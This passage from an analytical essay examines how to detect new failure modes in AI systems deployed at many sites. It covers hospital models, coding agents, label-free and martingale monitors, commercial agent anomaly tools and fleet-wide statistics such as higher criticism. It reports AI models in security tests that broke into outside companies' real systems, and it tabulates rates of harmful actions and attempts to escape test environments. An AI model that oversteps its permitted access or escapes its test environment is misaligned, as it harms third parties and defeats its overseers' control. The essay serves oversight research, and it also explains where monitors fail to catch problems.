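If p is 10 percent and the two models' errors are independent, both models will accept 1 percent of false claims. That share rises to 4.2 percent with ρ = 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured within model families, and to 3.3 percent with ρ = 0.26, their average across families. The improvement they measured was smaller. They applied simple classifiers to each model's internal activations, and pairing models from different families cut shared acceptance from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one type of classifier but raised it from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another.

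Pairwise correlations can also understate how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help*, found that 67 models all missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model fitted to every pair of models predicted 2.3 percent. The exact rate is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, and it also depends on the task. Joint failure became much more common when Chen gave models a set of graduate science questions in free-response form instead of multiple choice.

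All these studies used fixed sets of questions, so applying their findings to deployed systems in a new regime is an inference. There is also direct evidence that a shared model does not perform equally well everywhere. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, where the same sepsis model's accuracy varied. According to the University of Michigan's summary, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

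This rules out the claim that a model that fails at one hospital will fail at all of them. A weaker claim fits the study well, which is that if accuracy depends on the patients, hospitals with similar patients should have similar failures. In a new regime, many hospitals' patients change in a similar way, and this may affect the cancer centres but not the others.

### Repetition before recognition

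Irregular estimates that its incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Suppose a coding agent works in 5,000 offices, does 20 tasks a day in each, and fails in some new way on one task in 10,000. The fleet then produces ten such failures a day, but an average office has one every 500 days. After six months there have been about 1,800 failures, but roughly 95 percent of offices have had one or none, so few would have any reason to suspect a pattern.

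The mistaken simulations went unrecognised for about six months, from the January case to the review in July. The people affected did not shorten the delay much, as neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had noticed the intrusion. Dolin and colleagues warn that in hospitals, serious harm may already have happened by the time clinicians detect that a model has got worse.

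Some new classes are recognized sooner. COVID-19 was known worldwide before the share of patients with sepsis alerts doubled, and the nurses in Michigan complained within weeks. Once someone knew what to look for in the security tests, Anthropic needed only a day to find three cases among 141,006 runs. A shared model can also speed up the repair, because one update can reach every office. The claim therefore applies mainly to failures that are rare in any one place, leave few visible traces and have no obvious outside cause.

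### Objections to the argument as a whole

A developer could accept all four claims and still reply that most new regimes are harmless. The chest X-ray study by Kore and colleagues supports this, since average accuracy hardly moved when COVID-19 arrived. Anthropic's wider search does too. After the first review, the company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly of tests and training, for signs of internet access. The scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed, and the result was the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is one incident for every 2.3 million transcripts that needed a second look. (The scan looked for one kind of trouble, so it does not reveal what share of all new regimes is harmless.)

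The objection succeeds against a policy of shutting a system down whenever something new appears, but it is much weaker against investigating new regimes. If only one new regime in a hundred is harmful, but the fleet repeats that failure 1,800 times before anyone identifies it, then ignoring all hundred allows an average of 18 failures per regime. Whether an investigation is worth the money depends on what it costs and how bad the failures are, which can range from a clumsy email reply to a break-in at a real company.

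Another reply is that more general models will handle novelty by themselves. Anthropic's July post was cautiously hopeful about this because the newest of the three models was the one that stopped. But when the company reran that model from the moment at which it had backed off, it backed off again only about 5 percent of the time. The simulated tests give a mixed picture:

| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the test environment |
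|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did far better than Mythos 5 on both tests, but slightly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on the security exercise. Specific training may explain more of the difference than generality does. In Mythos 5's final training, Anthropic left out some exercises that reward a model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle, and it now considers that a mistake. If the pattern that Kim and colleagues found still holds, improving models also doesn't make their remaining errors less alike. And developers put more capable models into more complicated surroundings. A source familiar with the Meta case told CNN (2026) that tests have to become more complex as models improve, which leaves more room for mistakes in setting them up. So the objection gives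 good reason to expect fewer failures per task, but not to expect new regimes to stop mattering.

Of the three objections, the argument that incident reports are enough is the strongest when someone has noticed the harm and is willing to describe it. A report from OpenAI did start the chain that led to the other cases. But The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of its incidents at the end of July and felt that they did not require public disclosure.

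The reports that do appear can be hard to combine. The OECD's database seems to have logged the Meta incident twice on 6 August, with AI-written summaries. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) records changes to the other company's systems and classes them as harm to property. An analyst counting entries would find two incidents, one harmless and one harmful. Reports also can't cover a failure that nobody has noticed. Anthropic had reason to search because of OpenAI's disclosure, but it still needed its own transcripts to find the cases, and its first search missed the one from January.

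## What a single system's monitor can and cannot detect

Since people can only report the failures they notice, the developer of the triage model might give each of the 200 hospitals its own monitor. Even a simple CUSUM on the daily share of flagged patients would probably have caught the surge in sepsis alerts. But that alarm wouldn't show whether the model had got worse or what kind of change caused the surge. Some monitors try to answer those questions too, using only one system's data.

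### Disagreement as a substitute for labels

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a monitor that is meant to work without any labels from after a model's release. It should raise an alarm when a shift makes the model worse and stay silent when the shift is harmless.

The method relies on the fact that many slightly different models can fit the same training data about equally well. They mostly agree about patients who resemble those in the training data. For unfamiliar patients the training data did less to settle the answer, so the models tend to disagree, and the deployed model is more likely to be wrong. Engineers can count disagreements without knowing which answer is right. For the triage model, D3M would work like this:

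1. Engineers train the model so that its last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each patient. The average over that range gives the model's actual answer, and a random draw gives an alternative answer.
2. They take 50 familiar patients whom they held back from training and draw many complete sets of 50 alternative answers. For each set they compute the share of answers that differ from the model's own, and they keep the largest share. Repeating this with many batches of 50 shows how large that number gets when nothing has changed.
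3. After release, they do the same with 50 new patients. If the largest share falls in the top 10 percent of the values from step 2, D3M raises an alarm.

If the new patients come from the same distribution as the old ones, D3M raises a false alarm about 10 percent of the time, and engineers can choose a different rate. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that D3M flags harmful shifts but not harmless ones, under certain assumptions about the shift and how the true labels depend on the inputs. No such guarantee covers a pure concept shift such as the new guideline on blood clots, which D3M would miss because it computes everything from the inputs.

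Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three public datasets in which the shift was known to harm the model. The table gives the share of tests in which a monitor raised the alarm after 10 or 50 new cases. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method.

| Shift | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 50 cases | Detectron, 10 cases | Detectron, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from different hospitals | 38% | 69% | 24% | 82% |
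| A new version of a standard photo collection | 40% | 74% | 37% | 83% |
| Tissue slides from different hospitals | 89% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

D3M is much easier to run than Detectron but did not clearly outperform it. Detectron needs the original training data on site and has to train networks further for each check, whereas D3M only runs the existing model on new inputs. D3M's weakness is that its detection rate is noisy. On the heart disease records, the rate with 50 cases had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten separate runs, so a hospital that installs a single trained monitor might get a good one or a poor one.

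The most encouraging result for hospitals comes from a fourth dataset, of general internal medicine patients. A model trained on pre-2018 records to predict death within 14 days lost little or no accuracy in the following years, and D3M raised few alarms. When Nguyen and colleagues instead trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups that included other ages, accuracy clearly fell, and both D3M and the other methods detected the drop.

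### Accumulating evidence with martingales

D3M judges one batch at a time. A martingale accumulates evidence from the whole stream, as a CUSUM does, but with a different guarantee about false alarms. In probability theory, a martingale is a quantity, such as a gambler's fortune in a fair game, whose expected value after the next round equals its current value, whatever has happened so far.

Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, built such a game around a neural network that tries to tell new data from old. If nothing has changed, the network can't do better than chance and guesses correctly half the time. After n guesses, S_n of them correct, the fortune is

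M_n = e^{S_n} / ((1 + e)/2)^n.

The monitor's fortune starts at 1. Each correct guess multiplies it by 1.46 and each wrong guess by 0.54, so if right and wrong guesses are equally likely, the average factor is 1 and the game is fair. The monitor raises an alarm when the fortune reaches 100. Doob's inequality implies that in a fair game this has at most a 1 percent chance of ever happening, however long the game runs. A CUSUM, by contrast, eventually gives a false alarm.

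Hindy and colleagues ran two martingales at once to distinguish two kinds of shift. They used a flight simulator in which an aircraft taxis along a runway and a model estimates from camera images how far the aircraft has strayed from the centreline. A failing camera makes the images grainy but does not change the distribution of the estimates. A new airport with a runway of a different width changes both the images and the distribution of the estimates. One martingale monitored the images and the other monitored the estimates, so that engineers would know whether to replace the camera or collect new training data.

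Over 100 trials, the martingales identified the failing camera after 15 observations on average and the new airport after 22. An older martingale method needed 38 and 63. Neither method gave a false alarm or missed a shift. The average of 15 is close to the fastest possible, since even 12 correct guesses in a row leave the fortune just short of 100.

These shifts were present from the first observation. Detection would be slower in a real deployment, where a shift can follow an ordinary period. The fortune tends to shrink during such a period, since one correct and one wrong guess together multiply it by 0.79. By the formula, after 100 uneventful observations it would take about 44 correct guesses in a row for the fortune to reach 100, compared with 13 at the start. Engineers can restart the game at intervals, but each restart brings a new 1 percent chance of a false alarm.

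### Too little data

The shifts in the simulator were also obvious enough for the network to guess right nearly every time. If a fainter shift allowed only 60 percent correct guesses, the fortune would usually shrink with the settings that Hindy and colleagues used, because it grows in the long run only if more than 62 percent of guesses are correct. With bets tuned to the size of the shift, the fortune would reach 100 after about 230 observations. An emergency department with 100 arrivals a day would collect that many observations in under three days, while a rural clinic that runs the model ten times a week would need more than five months.

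Rare conditions are a harder problem, because tuning cannot help a monitor that has no cases to analyse. For example, a condition might arise once per 100,000 system-days (a system-day is one system running for one day).

| Systems in the fleet | Average wait for the next case |
|---|---|
| 1 | 274 years |
| 200 | 500 days |
| 10,000 | 10 days |

A fleet of 10,000 systems would have about 37 cases a year, spread even more thinly than the coding agent's failures in 5,000 offices. If the cases are independent and equally likely everywhere, the chance that any system has two in that year is only about one in 15. A single operator may be sensible to ignore something that happens once in 274 years, but the developer has about 37 cases a year to worry about.

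Independence is a strong assumption. If the condition reaches 100 systems at a time, as a virus or a faulty update might, the yearly average stays the same but outbreaks are about 1,000 days apart. The arithmetic also covers only how often cases occur. A case every ten days in a fleet's logs is useful only if somebody can recognise it and connect it with the others.

### A baseline that moves with the data

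Many commercial monitors learn what is normal from recent history. Boomi's *Detecting anomalies*, the manual for a tool that tracks AI agents, describes a normal range for each metric based on a 30-day baseline. If such a baseline moves forward every day, it can absorb slow change, like the hospital baseline that engineers replaced every three months. For example, if an agent's output starts at 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) per task and grows by five a day, it will nearly triple in a year without ever exceeding the average of the past 30 days by more than about 78 tokens.

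A second, fixed baseline solves this problem, but operators may avoid one for fear of constant alarms about harmless changes. D3M's results on the internal medicine records suggest that the risk of such alarms depends on which statistic is monitored. D3M used reference values from before 2018 and still raised few alarms in later years, because it tracks signs of harm rather than every difference in the data.

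### A local fault or a general change

In a single system's data, a fault in the system can look exactly like a change in the world. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. If recorded listening time falls, people may be listening less, in which case more of them will cancel. Or the software may have failed to match users with their listening records and filled in zeros, in which case customers are no more likely to cancel than before.

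Leest and colleagues simulated both causes, separately and together, and tried to estimate the model's current accuracy without new labels. One standard method assumes the customers have changed, and another assumes only the records have changed. The table shows how far the estimates were from the true F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

| Actual cause | Assuming no effect on accuracy | Assuming the customers changed | Assuming the records changed |
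|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Matching failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was correct. When both causes were present, an engineer would have done better to assume that accuracy hadn't changed than to use these methods.

Comparison with other systems could often help distinguish a data fault from a real change in the patients. If blood results drop to zero at only one of the 200 hospitals, a broken connection to the laboratory is a more likely cause than a change in the patients. If admissions for breathing trouble rise at every hospital in a region, the patients have probably changed. This inference can fail, because one bad software update can break the same connection at many hospitals on the same day.

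Some products already make a partial comparison of this kind. SecureAuth's *Anomaly detection* describes detectors that compare each user or AI agent with its own history and sometimes also report its rank among its peers. But Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *LumiMAS*, observe that even in multi-agent systems, most monitoring tools analyse each agent separately and overlook failures of the system as a whole.

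A hospital without access to its peers' data can follow Leest and colleagues' recommendation to add checks to the software that prepares the model's inputs, such as a record of whether each lookup found a match. In their experiments, which used real datasets with simulated faults, treating the two causes separately generally improved the estimates. These checks can identify only faults that someone anticipated, but for common faults they may be quicker and more reliable than comparing data with 199 other hospitals.

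### Lists fixed in advance

The aircraft monitor had two possible diagnoses, a bad camera or a new airport. Smoke drifting across the runway would probably blur the images without changing the aircraft's path, which matches the pattern for a bad camera. The alarm would be correct, but engineers who acted on the diagnosis would replace a working camera.

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which was in private preview in September 2026, monitors AI agents that businesses run on Google's cloud. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. The first uses simple statistical models to flag unusual sessions in the logs. The second analyzes each flagged session and produces a verdict with a plain-language explanation. The third examines individual tool calls, which are the commands an agent gives to other software.

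*Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up stock for a shop. A user asks for 100 items at a time, and the agent repeats the call until it has handed over the entire catalogue. The log may contain no errors or explicit policy breaches, but the pattern is unusual.

The product's default detectors cover misuse of tools, abuse of identities and privileges, failures that spread through a workflow, agents that abandon their role, and excessive use of resources. These categories are broad enough that a new kind of failure could well fall under one of them. For example, an agent that breaks out of a test environment by a method nobody has recorded before has still abandoned its role.

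But a broad category does not guarantee detection. In September the product already covered excessive use of resources, including rising token use. In December Google added a detector for three specific patterns of wasted tokens: one enormous reply, repeated rewriting of the same answer, and endless requests for variations. *Google previews a tool to catch AI assistants running up your bills* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Google's test on simulated reviews of legal documents. The original system caught 29 percent of the sessions designed to run up token use. With the new detector it caught 76 percent, and false alarms on demanding but legitimate work did not increase. The original system therefore missed most cases of a problem already on its list until engineers described it in more detail, which they cannot do for a regime that no one has recorded.

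Google is also working on a way for customers to define their own anomalies in ordinary language and test the definitions on past traffic. This would be more useful to a company that knows what it wants to forbid than to one that doesn't know what to look for.

For a fleet, it matters whether Google's first layer compares a session with the same agent's history, with all of one customer's agents, or with agents across many customers. Google Cloud's overview does not specify which baseline it uses. In Google Cloud's reference entry for developers, a finding consists of a confidence score for one session, the detectors that flagged it and links to the relevant steps in the log. The finding has no field for similar sessions elsewhere. If 40 companies each had one strange session of the same kind, the documented output would be 40 separate findings, and someone would still have to notice that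 they were similar.

### Where a local monitor does better

A local monitor can act before any data leave the site. Anthropic's auto mode, for instance, checks each of a coding agent's actions before it runs and can block it. A fleet monitor first has to collect records from many places, and by then the action is over. But some local monitors are also too slow to block an action. Google's token detector runs about two minutes behind the conversation, so people can use it to explain what went wrong, but it can't prevent the first mistake. D3M could run on a small computer inside a hospital, with no connection to the developer, but it also has to wait for a batch of patients.

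Local monitors can also judge behaviour against what is normal for their own organisation's agents. Microsoft's *Create custom analytics rules for agent anomaly detection* advises customers to add their own rules to the built-in ones, because normal behaviour depends on the data and tools each organisation's agents use. Pillar Security's *Missing Agent-Specific Anomaly Detection* gives an invented example in which a coding agent normally makes five tool calls per session and an attacker's session makes 200. That is forty times the agent's usual number, but it would look ordinary in a fleet that also contains research agents which routinely make 150 or 250 calls. A fleet monitor can avoid this mistake by comparing each agent with similar agents, but someone has to decide which agents are similar, and local staff often know that best.

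A single system's monitor is also good at detecting severe one-off events. Suppose each of the 200 hospitals sends the developer a daily score measured in standard deviations from its own normal level. A laboratory machine fails at one hospital, and its score jumps to 10 while the rest stay near 0. That hospital's own monitor would raise the alarm at once, since chance practically never produces such a score. The fleet average, however, would rise by only 10/200, or 0.05. This is less than the average's ordinary variation of 1/√200, or about 0.07, so a fleet monitor that tracked only the average would probably miss the failure. Some events, such as an agent publishing a harmful software package, are so serious that a developer would want a local monitor to catch even one, however good the fleet monitor is.

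## Combining weak evidence from many systems

A fleet average can miss one broken laboratory machine, but it is much better at detecting a faint, widespread change. Suppose 10,000 offices run the same coding agent, and each sends the developer one score a day, measured in standard deviations from that office's normal level. Assume for now that the scores are independent and follow a standard normal distribution when nothing has changed.

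Suppose a new regime raises the daily scores of 500 out of 10,000 offices by 0.5. This change can't be detected from one office's scores, because a score of 0.5 or more occurs on 31 percent of ordinary days. Even after four days, an affected office's total would be only one standard deviation above normal. But the sum of all 10,000 scores rises by 500 × 0.5 = 250 each day. The standard deviation of that sum is √10,000 = 100, so the one-day rise is 2.5 standard deviations. Over four days, the sum rises by 1,000 and its standard deviation is 200, so the rise is 5 standard deviations. A rise that large happens by chance about once in 3.5 million tries.

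Counting the offices' own alarms would not reveal the new regime. If each local monitor raised an alarm at a score above 4, the developer would expect 0.3 alarms a day in normal times and 0.4 under the new regime.

Now suppose the regime affects only 20 offices but raises each of their scores by 3. The sum rises by 60, or 0.6 standard deviations, which is too little to notice. This time the local alarms are informative, because we would expect about 3.5 offices to score above 4, compared with 0.3 by chance.

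### Sums, maxima and mixtures

Summing scores across systems suits faint changes that affect many systems, while taking the maximum score suits strong changes that affect only a few. A developer watching for new regimes does not know in advance which kind to expect. Tartakovsky and Spivak (2023) point out in *Quickest Changepoint Detection in General Multistream Stochastic Models* that N streams have 2^N − 1 possible sets of affected members, which for 200 hospitals is a 61-digit number.

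Xie and Siegmund (2013), in *Sequential Multi-Sensor Change-Point Detection*, proposed a compromise called a mixture procedure. It needs a guess, p₀, at the share of streams that a change would affect. For each date on which the change might have begun, the procedure computes U for every stream, the stream's total since that date in standard deviations, with negative values set to zero. It then adds up

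log(1 − p₀ + p₀ exp(U²/2))

over all streams, and raises an alarm if the largest of these totals exceeds a threshold. With p₀ = 0.1, a stream with U = 1 contributes 0.06 and a stream with U = 4 contributes 5.7, about 90 times as much. Thousands of ordinary streams therefore add little noise, while several moderately high ones can still add up to an alarm.

Xie and Siegmund compared several rules on 100 simulated streams, using a shift of one standard deviation. They tuned each rule to give a false alarm about once in 5,000 steps. The table shows the average number of steps until detection.

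| Streams affected | Maximum | Sum of CUSUMs | Mixture, p₀ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 53.2 | 31.6 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 15.7 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 8.6 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The maximum was fastest when a single stream had changed, and the mixture was fastest of the three in every other row. The guess at p₀ did not have to be very accurate, and guessing too high seemed to do less harm than guessing too low. A developer who has no idea what p₀ should be can run two mixtures side by side. In a test with 400 streams, a pair with p₀ = 0.02 and p₀ = 0.33 needed 17.8 steps to find a change in one stream, while a single mixture with p₀ = 0.1 needed 23.3. The pair was also faster when 160 streams had shifted by a small amount, taking 12.3 steps compared with 14.4.

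The mixture assumes that all affected streams changed on the same date, which fits fleets badly. COVID-19, for example, reached the hospitals with the sepsis model at different times. The sum of CUSUMs allows a different starting date for each stream. Xie and Siegmund suggest that it could be useful in such cases, but their comparison did not test them.

### Higher criticism

Another method, higher criticism, doesn't require guessing the share of affected systems. It goes back to a story the statistician John Tukey told his students at Princeton in 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5 percent level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed judging the whole set of tests by the difference between the observed and expected shares of significant results, measured in standard deviations,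 which is −0.43 for the psychologist.

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, extended the idea from the 5 percent level to all levels at once. One use they had in mind was the early detection of a biological attack, when a few places report slightly more of some symptom but none yet has a wildly elevated rate. For a fleet, the method works like this:

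1. Convert each system's score to a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a score at least that high.
2. Sort the p-values from the smallest, p_(1), to the largest, p_(N).
3. Compute

HC = max over i ≤ α₀N of √N (i/N − p_(i)) / √(p_(i)(1 − p_(i)))

where α₀ is the largest share of the p-values to consider, often one half. In words, the formula tries every possible alarm threshold, counts how many more systems exceed it than chance would predict, and keeps the most surprising excess. The table does this for a few thresholds in the two examples, after one day. The figures in brackets are the excess in standard deviations.

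| Threshold | Expected by chance | 500 offices shifted by 0.5 | 20 offices shifted by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,587 | 1,662 (2.1) | 1,603 (0.4) |
| 2 | 228 | 250 (1.5) | 244 (1.1) |
| 3 | 13.5 | 15.9 (0.7) | 23.5 (2.7) |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 (0.2) | 3.5 (5.6) |

In the faint case, the best of these thresholds is 1, twice the size of the shift. Donoho and Jin found that this factor of two holds generally for faint, rare changes when the number of tests is very large. As the threshold rises, fewer scores from changed systems exceed it, but the number from unchanged systems falls faster.

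With many thresholds, one will look surprising by chance. The review *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) reports simulations of HC when nothing has changed. With between 1,000 and 125,000 tests, HC exceeds about 4.75 in 5 percent of cases and about 10 in 1 percent. These limits are high because one tiny p-value can inflate HC. For a variant that skips p-values below 1/N, the corresponding limits are only about 3.2 and 4.0.

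After four days, the best threshold in the faint example gives an excess of about 4.8 standard deviations. The plain sum gives 5 and has a lower cutoff, 1.64, which it exceeds by chance only 5 percent of the time. Higher criticism can therefore detect rare changes but has somewhat less power against widespread ones. It can also use two-sided p-values, which help when a regime raises scores in some offices and lowers them in others, since those changes would cancel out in a sum.

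### The detection boundary

Some changes are too faint and too rare for any method. To describe the limit, Donoho and Jin write the share of affected systems as N^−β and the size of the shift as √(2r log N), where log is the natural logarithm. A larger β means a rarer change and a larger r a stronger one. When N is very large, reliable detection is possible if r is greater than ρ*(β) and impossible if r is smaller, where

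ρ*(β) = β − 1/2 for 1/2 < β ≤ 3/4

ρ*(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))² for 3/4 < β < 1.

Yuri Ingster derived this boundary for the ideal test, which requires both r and β. Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the boundary without requiring either value. The maximum does as well only when β is at least 3/4. In a fleet of 10,000, β = 3/4 corresponds to 10 affected systems and β = 1/2 to 100, so in theory higher criticism has an advantage over the maximum when a change affects between 10 and 100 systems.

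*Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) instead gives the boundary as the rarest change detectable for a shift of a given size. For r up to 1/4, this is β = 1/2 + r. In a fleet of 10,000, a shift of 2 would be detectable in one day if it reached about 14 systems. But the formula underestimates how many systems must shift in a fleet this small. For a shift of 0.5 it gives 88 systems, yet shifting that many would move the sum by less than half a standard deviation and barely increase the number of high scores.

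A lasting regime becomes easier to detect as days pass. After Δ days, the total for a system with a daily shift of μ lies μ√Δ standard deviations above normal, which has the same effect as multiplying r by Δ. Gong, Kipnis and Xie (2024), in *Higher-Criticism for Sparse Multi-Stream Change-Point Detection*, used this to find the shortest possible detection delay. They run a CUSUM or a similar test on every stream, convert the results to p-values and combine these by higher criticism each day. If the change moves the average of the affected streams but leaves their variance alone, the delay approaches

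Δ* = ⌈ρ*(β)/r⌉

as the number of streams grows, where the brackets mean rounding up. They also prove that no other way of combining the same p-values into an alarm can beat this, provided that smaller p-values always count as stronger evidence.

Suppose 20 offices out of 10,000 shift by 1. Then β = 1 − log 20/log 10,000 = 0.675, so ρ* = 0.175. The shift gives r = 1/(2 log 10,000) = 0.054. The ratio ρ*/r is 3.2, and the delay is 4 days.

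Detection would take longer in a real fleet of that size. The next table comes from simulations by Gong and colleagues with 10,000 streams and about one false alarm every 5,000 steps. The shift appears to have been 1, since their results for 100 streams match Xie and Siegmund's for a shift of 1.

| Streams affected | Smallest p-value | Higher criticism | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.8 | 25.8 | 64.5 |
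| 10 | 12.7 | 12.4 | 13.9 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 1.0 |

With 20 streams affected, the delay should lie between 6.7 and 12.4 steps, roughly two to three times the theoretical 4. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that convergence to the limit is slow. Their proof also covers only monitoring periods that are short compared with log N (about 9 for a fleet of 10,000), but the simulations ran for much longer.

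Higher criticism also does less well in the table than in theory. It is barely faster than the smallest p-value for up to 10 affected streams, and slower than the mixture for 100 or more. But it is never far behind the other methods, which makes it useful when the developer knows nothing about the coming change. A developer could also run it alongside a plain sum or a mixture and allot half of the acceptable false alarms to each.

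### Something changed, or these systems changed

All the rules so far detect that something has changed somewhere in the fleet, but investigators also need to know where. In their review, Halme and Koivunen treat detecting a change separately from identifying the changed streams, because the latter requires making many decisions at once, each of which can be wrong.

In the faint example, the sum after four days is 5 standard deviations above normal, so the developer can be practically certain that something has happened. But if the developer then listed every office whose own four-day total is more than 2 standard deviations above normal, the list would have about 295 offices, of which only 79 would have changed. The other 216, or 73 percent, would be there by chance.

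The systems that higher criticism flags as possibly affected are those whose p-values are no larger than the one at which the formula reaches its maximum. Gong and colleagues prove how soon their alarm will come, but they give no limit on the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged systems that are unaffected.

*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2026) proves that any procedure with a finite average run length, the usual measure of false alarms, has a worst-case false discovery rate of one. The average run length is the average time to the first false alarm. If no system ever changes, such a procedure will still eventually report that some system has, and if the developer reads the report at that moment, every system named in it is a false discovery. This is true even if the first false alarm takes 10,000 days on average.

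This matters in practice because developers tend to read reports when an alarm goes off, and the effect can be large even when real changes occur. Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 streams for 400 steps and applied a method by Gandy and Lau that keeps the false discovery rate below 5 percent on any date chosen in advance. When they measured the rate at the first report instead, it was 91 percent if no streams had changed. It was still 62 percent if half of the streams changed at step 101, mainly because the first report often came before the change.

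### Error over patience

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose to judge errors relative to how long the developer has waited. They define error over patience as the largest possible value of

(false discovery rate when the developer stops and reads the report) / (expected time until then)

over all patterns of change and all rules for deciding when to stop. If this is at most α, any report that takes B days on average has a false discovery rate of at most αB. A developer who wants 5 percent over one year sets α = 0.05/365. The average run length is then at least 1/α, or 7,300 days. The guarantee weakens with time, however. At the same setting, the limit for a report after ten years would be 50 percent, and after twenty years it would allow anything.

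The procedure that achieves this uses e-detectors, which are close relatives of the martingale monitor. The difference is that an e-detector receives another unit of money every day and bets everything it has:

M_t = (M_{t−1} + 1) × L_t, with M_0 = 0.

Here L_t is f1(x_t)/f0(x_t), the ratio of the probability densities of today's score with and without a change. L_t averages 1 if nothing has changed, so after t days the expected fortune is at most t, the total amount paid in. This version of M is called the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, and a form of the CUSUM is also an e-detector. The daily payment removes a weakness of the martingale monitor, whose fortune shrinks during uneventful periods. If a change comes on day 300, the detector has a new unit to multiply that day.

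For a fleet of K systems, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run one e-detector for each system.
2. Each day, sort the K values from largest to smallest.
3. Find the largest number r for which the r-th value is at least K/(αr).
4. Name the r systems with the largest values.

With 10,000 offices and a limit of 5 percent over a year, the threshold for M is 73 million for an office that stands out alone. If 20 offices stand out together, the threshold for each is only 3.65 million. For a shift of 1, the logarithm of M grows by about 0.5 a day, so a lone office takes roughly 36 days to reach its threshold and a typical member of the group takes about 30. Higher criticism would probably have raised a general alarm within 7 to 12 days at a comparable rate of false alarms.

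Much of that gap is unavoidable. If the offices are independent, data from the other 19 can't show whether the twentieth has changed, so that evidence has to come from the twentieth's own data. The other offices only lower the threshold for flagging it, because the false discovery rate limits the expected share of flags that are wrong, and one mistake is a smaller share of a long list of flagged offices than of a short one.

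In simulations in which 50 of 100 streams shifted by 0.5, the new procedure made its first report about 29 steps after the change, correctly identifying two of the 50 on average. It took 77 steps to identify 80 percent of the shifted streams. Separate charts with no correction for the number of streams took 68 steps, but when nothing had changed they gave a false alarm within 400 steps in 97 percent of runs, compared with 3 percent for the new procedure. The correction therefore added nine steps, which seems a small delay for so large a reduction in false alarms.

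In a new regime f1 is unknown, but a wrong guess only slows detection. The guarantee still holds because L_t averages 1 as long as nothing has changed and f0 is right. Bayesian methods are more vulnerable to wrong assumptions because they start from assumptions about when and how often changes occur. One of them reported changes much sooner than the e-detectors when the simulated changes followed its assumptions, but when nothing changed, its first report had a false discovery rate of 95 percent.

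The guarantee of Dandapanthula and Ramdas assumes a fixed set of systems, while real fleets gain and lose customers. *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (Lee, Chen and Li, 2025) allows systems to join and leave, but it limits the false discovery rate on each fixed date rather than at the first alarm. A developer who reports on the first of every month could use this method and would usually detect changes somewhat sooner. A developer who reads reports only when an alarm goes off should prefer the error-over-patience criterion.

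### Scores that move together

The sum in the first example depends heavily on the scores being independent. But two hospitals in one city share a flu season, and 10,000 coding agents may all slow down when one cloud provider has an outage. The formula that reduced nine AI judges to about two effective votes also applies to a sum of scores. If every pair of scores has a correlation ρ of 0.001, the 10,000 offices are equivalent to about 909 independent ones. Expanding the fleet to 100,000 offices would raise that only to about 990, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1,000 here.

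The standard deviation of the daily sum is then 332 instead of 100. The regime that shifts 500 offices by 0.5 moves the sum by only 0.75 standard deviations a day, so the combined evidence takes 44 days to reach five standard deviations instead of four days, even if the shared noise is independent from day to day. A developer who wrongly assumed independence would also get frequent false alarms. They would set a three-standard-deviation limit at 300, which is less than one actual standard deviation, and chance alone would exceed it on 18 percent of days.

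Detecting such a small correlation by comparing two offices would take about four million days of data. But it is easy to detect from the history of the sum, by checking whether the sum has varied by 100 or by 332. It is therefore safest to set the threshold from the past behaviour of the combined statistic instead of calculating it from the behaviour of single systems.

Shared noise affects counts of extreme scores much less. With ρ = 0.001, it typically moves every score by about 0.03, which changes the expected number of scores above 4 from 0.3 to between 0.3 and 0.4. The 20 offices with a shift of 3 would stand out nearly as clearly as before.

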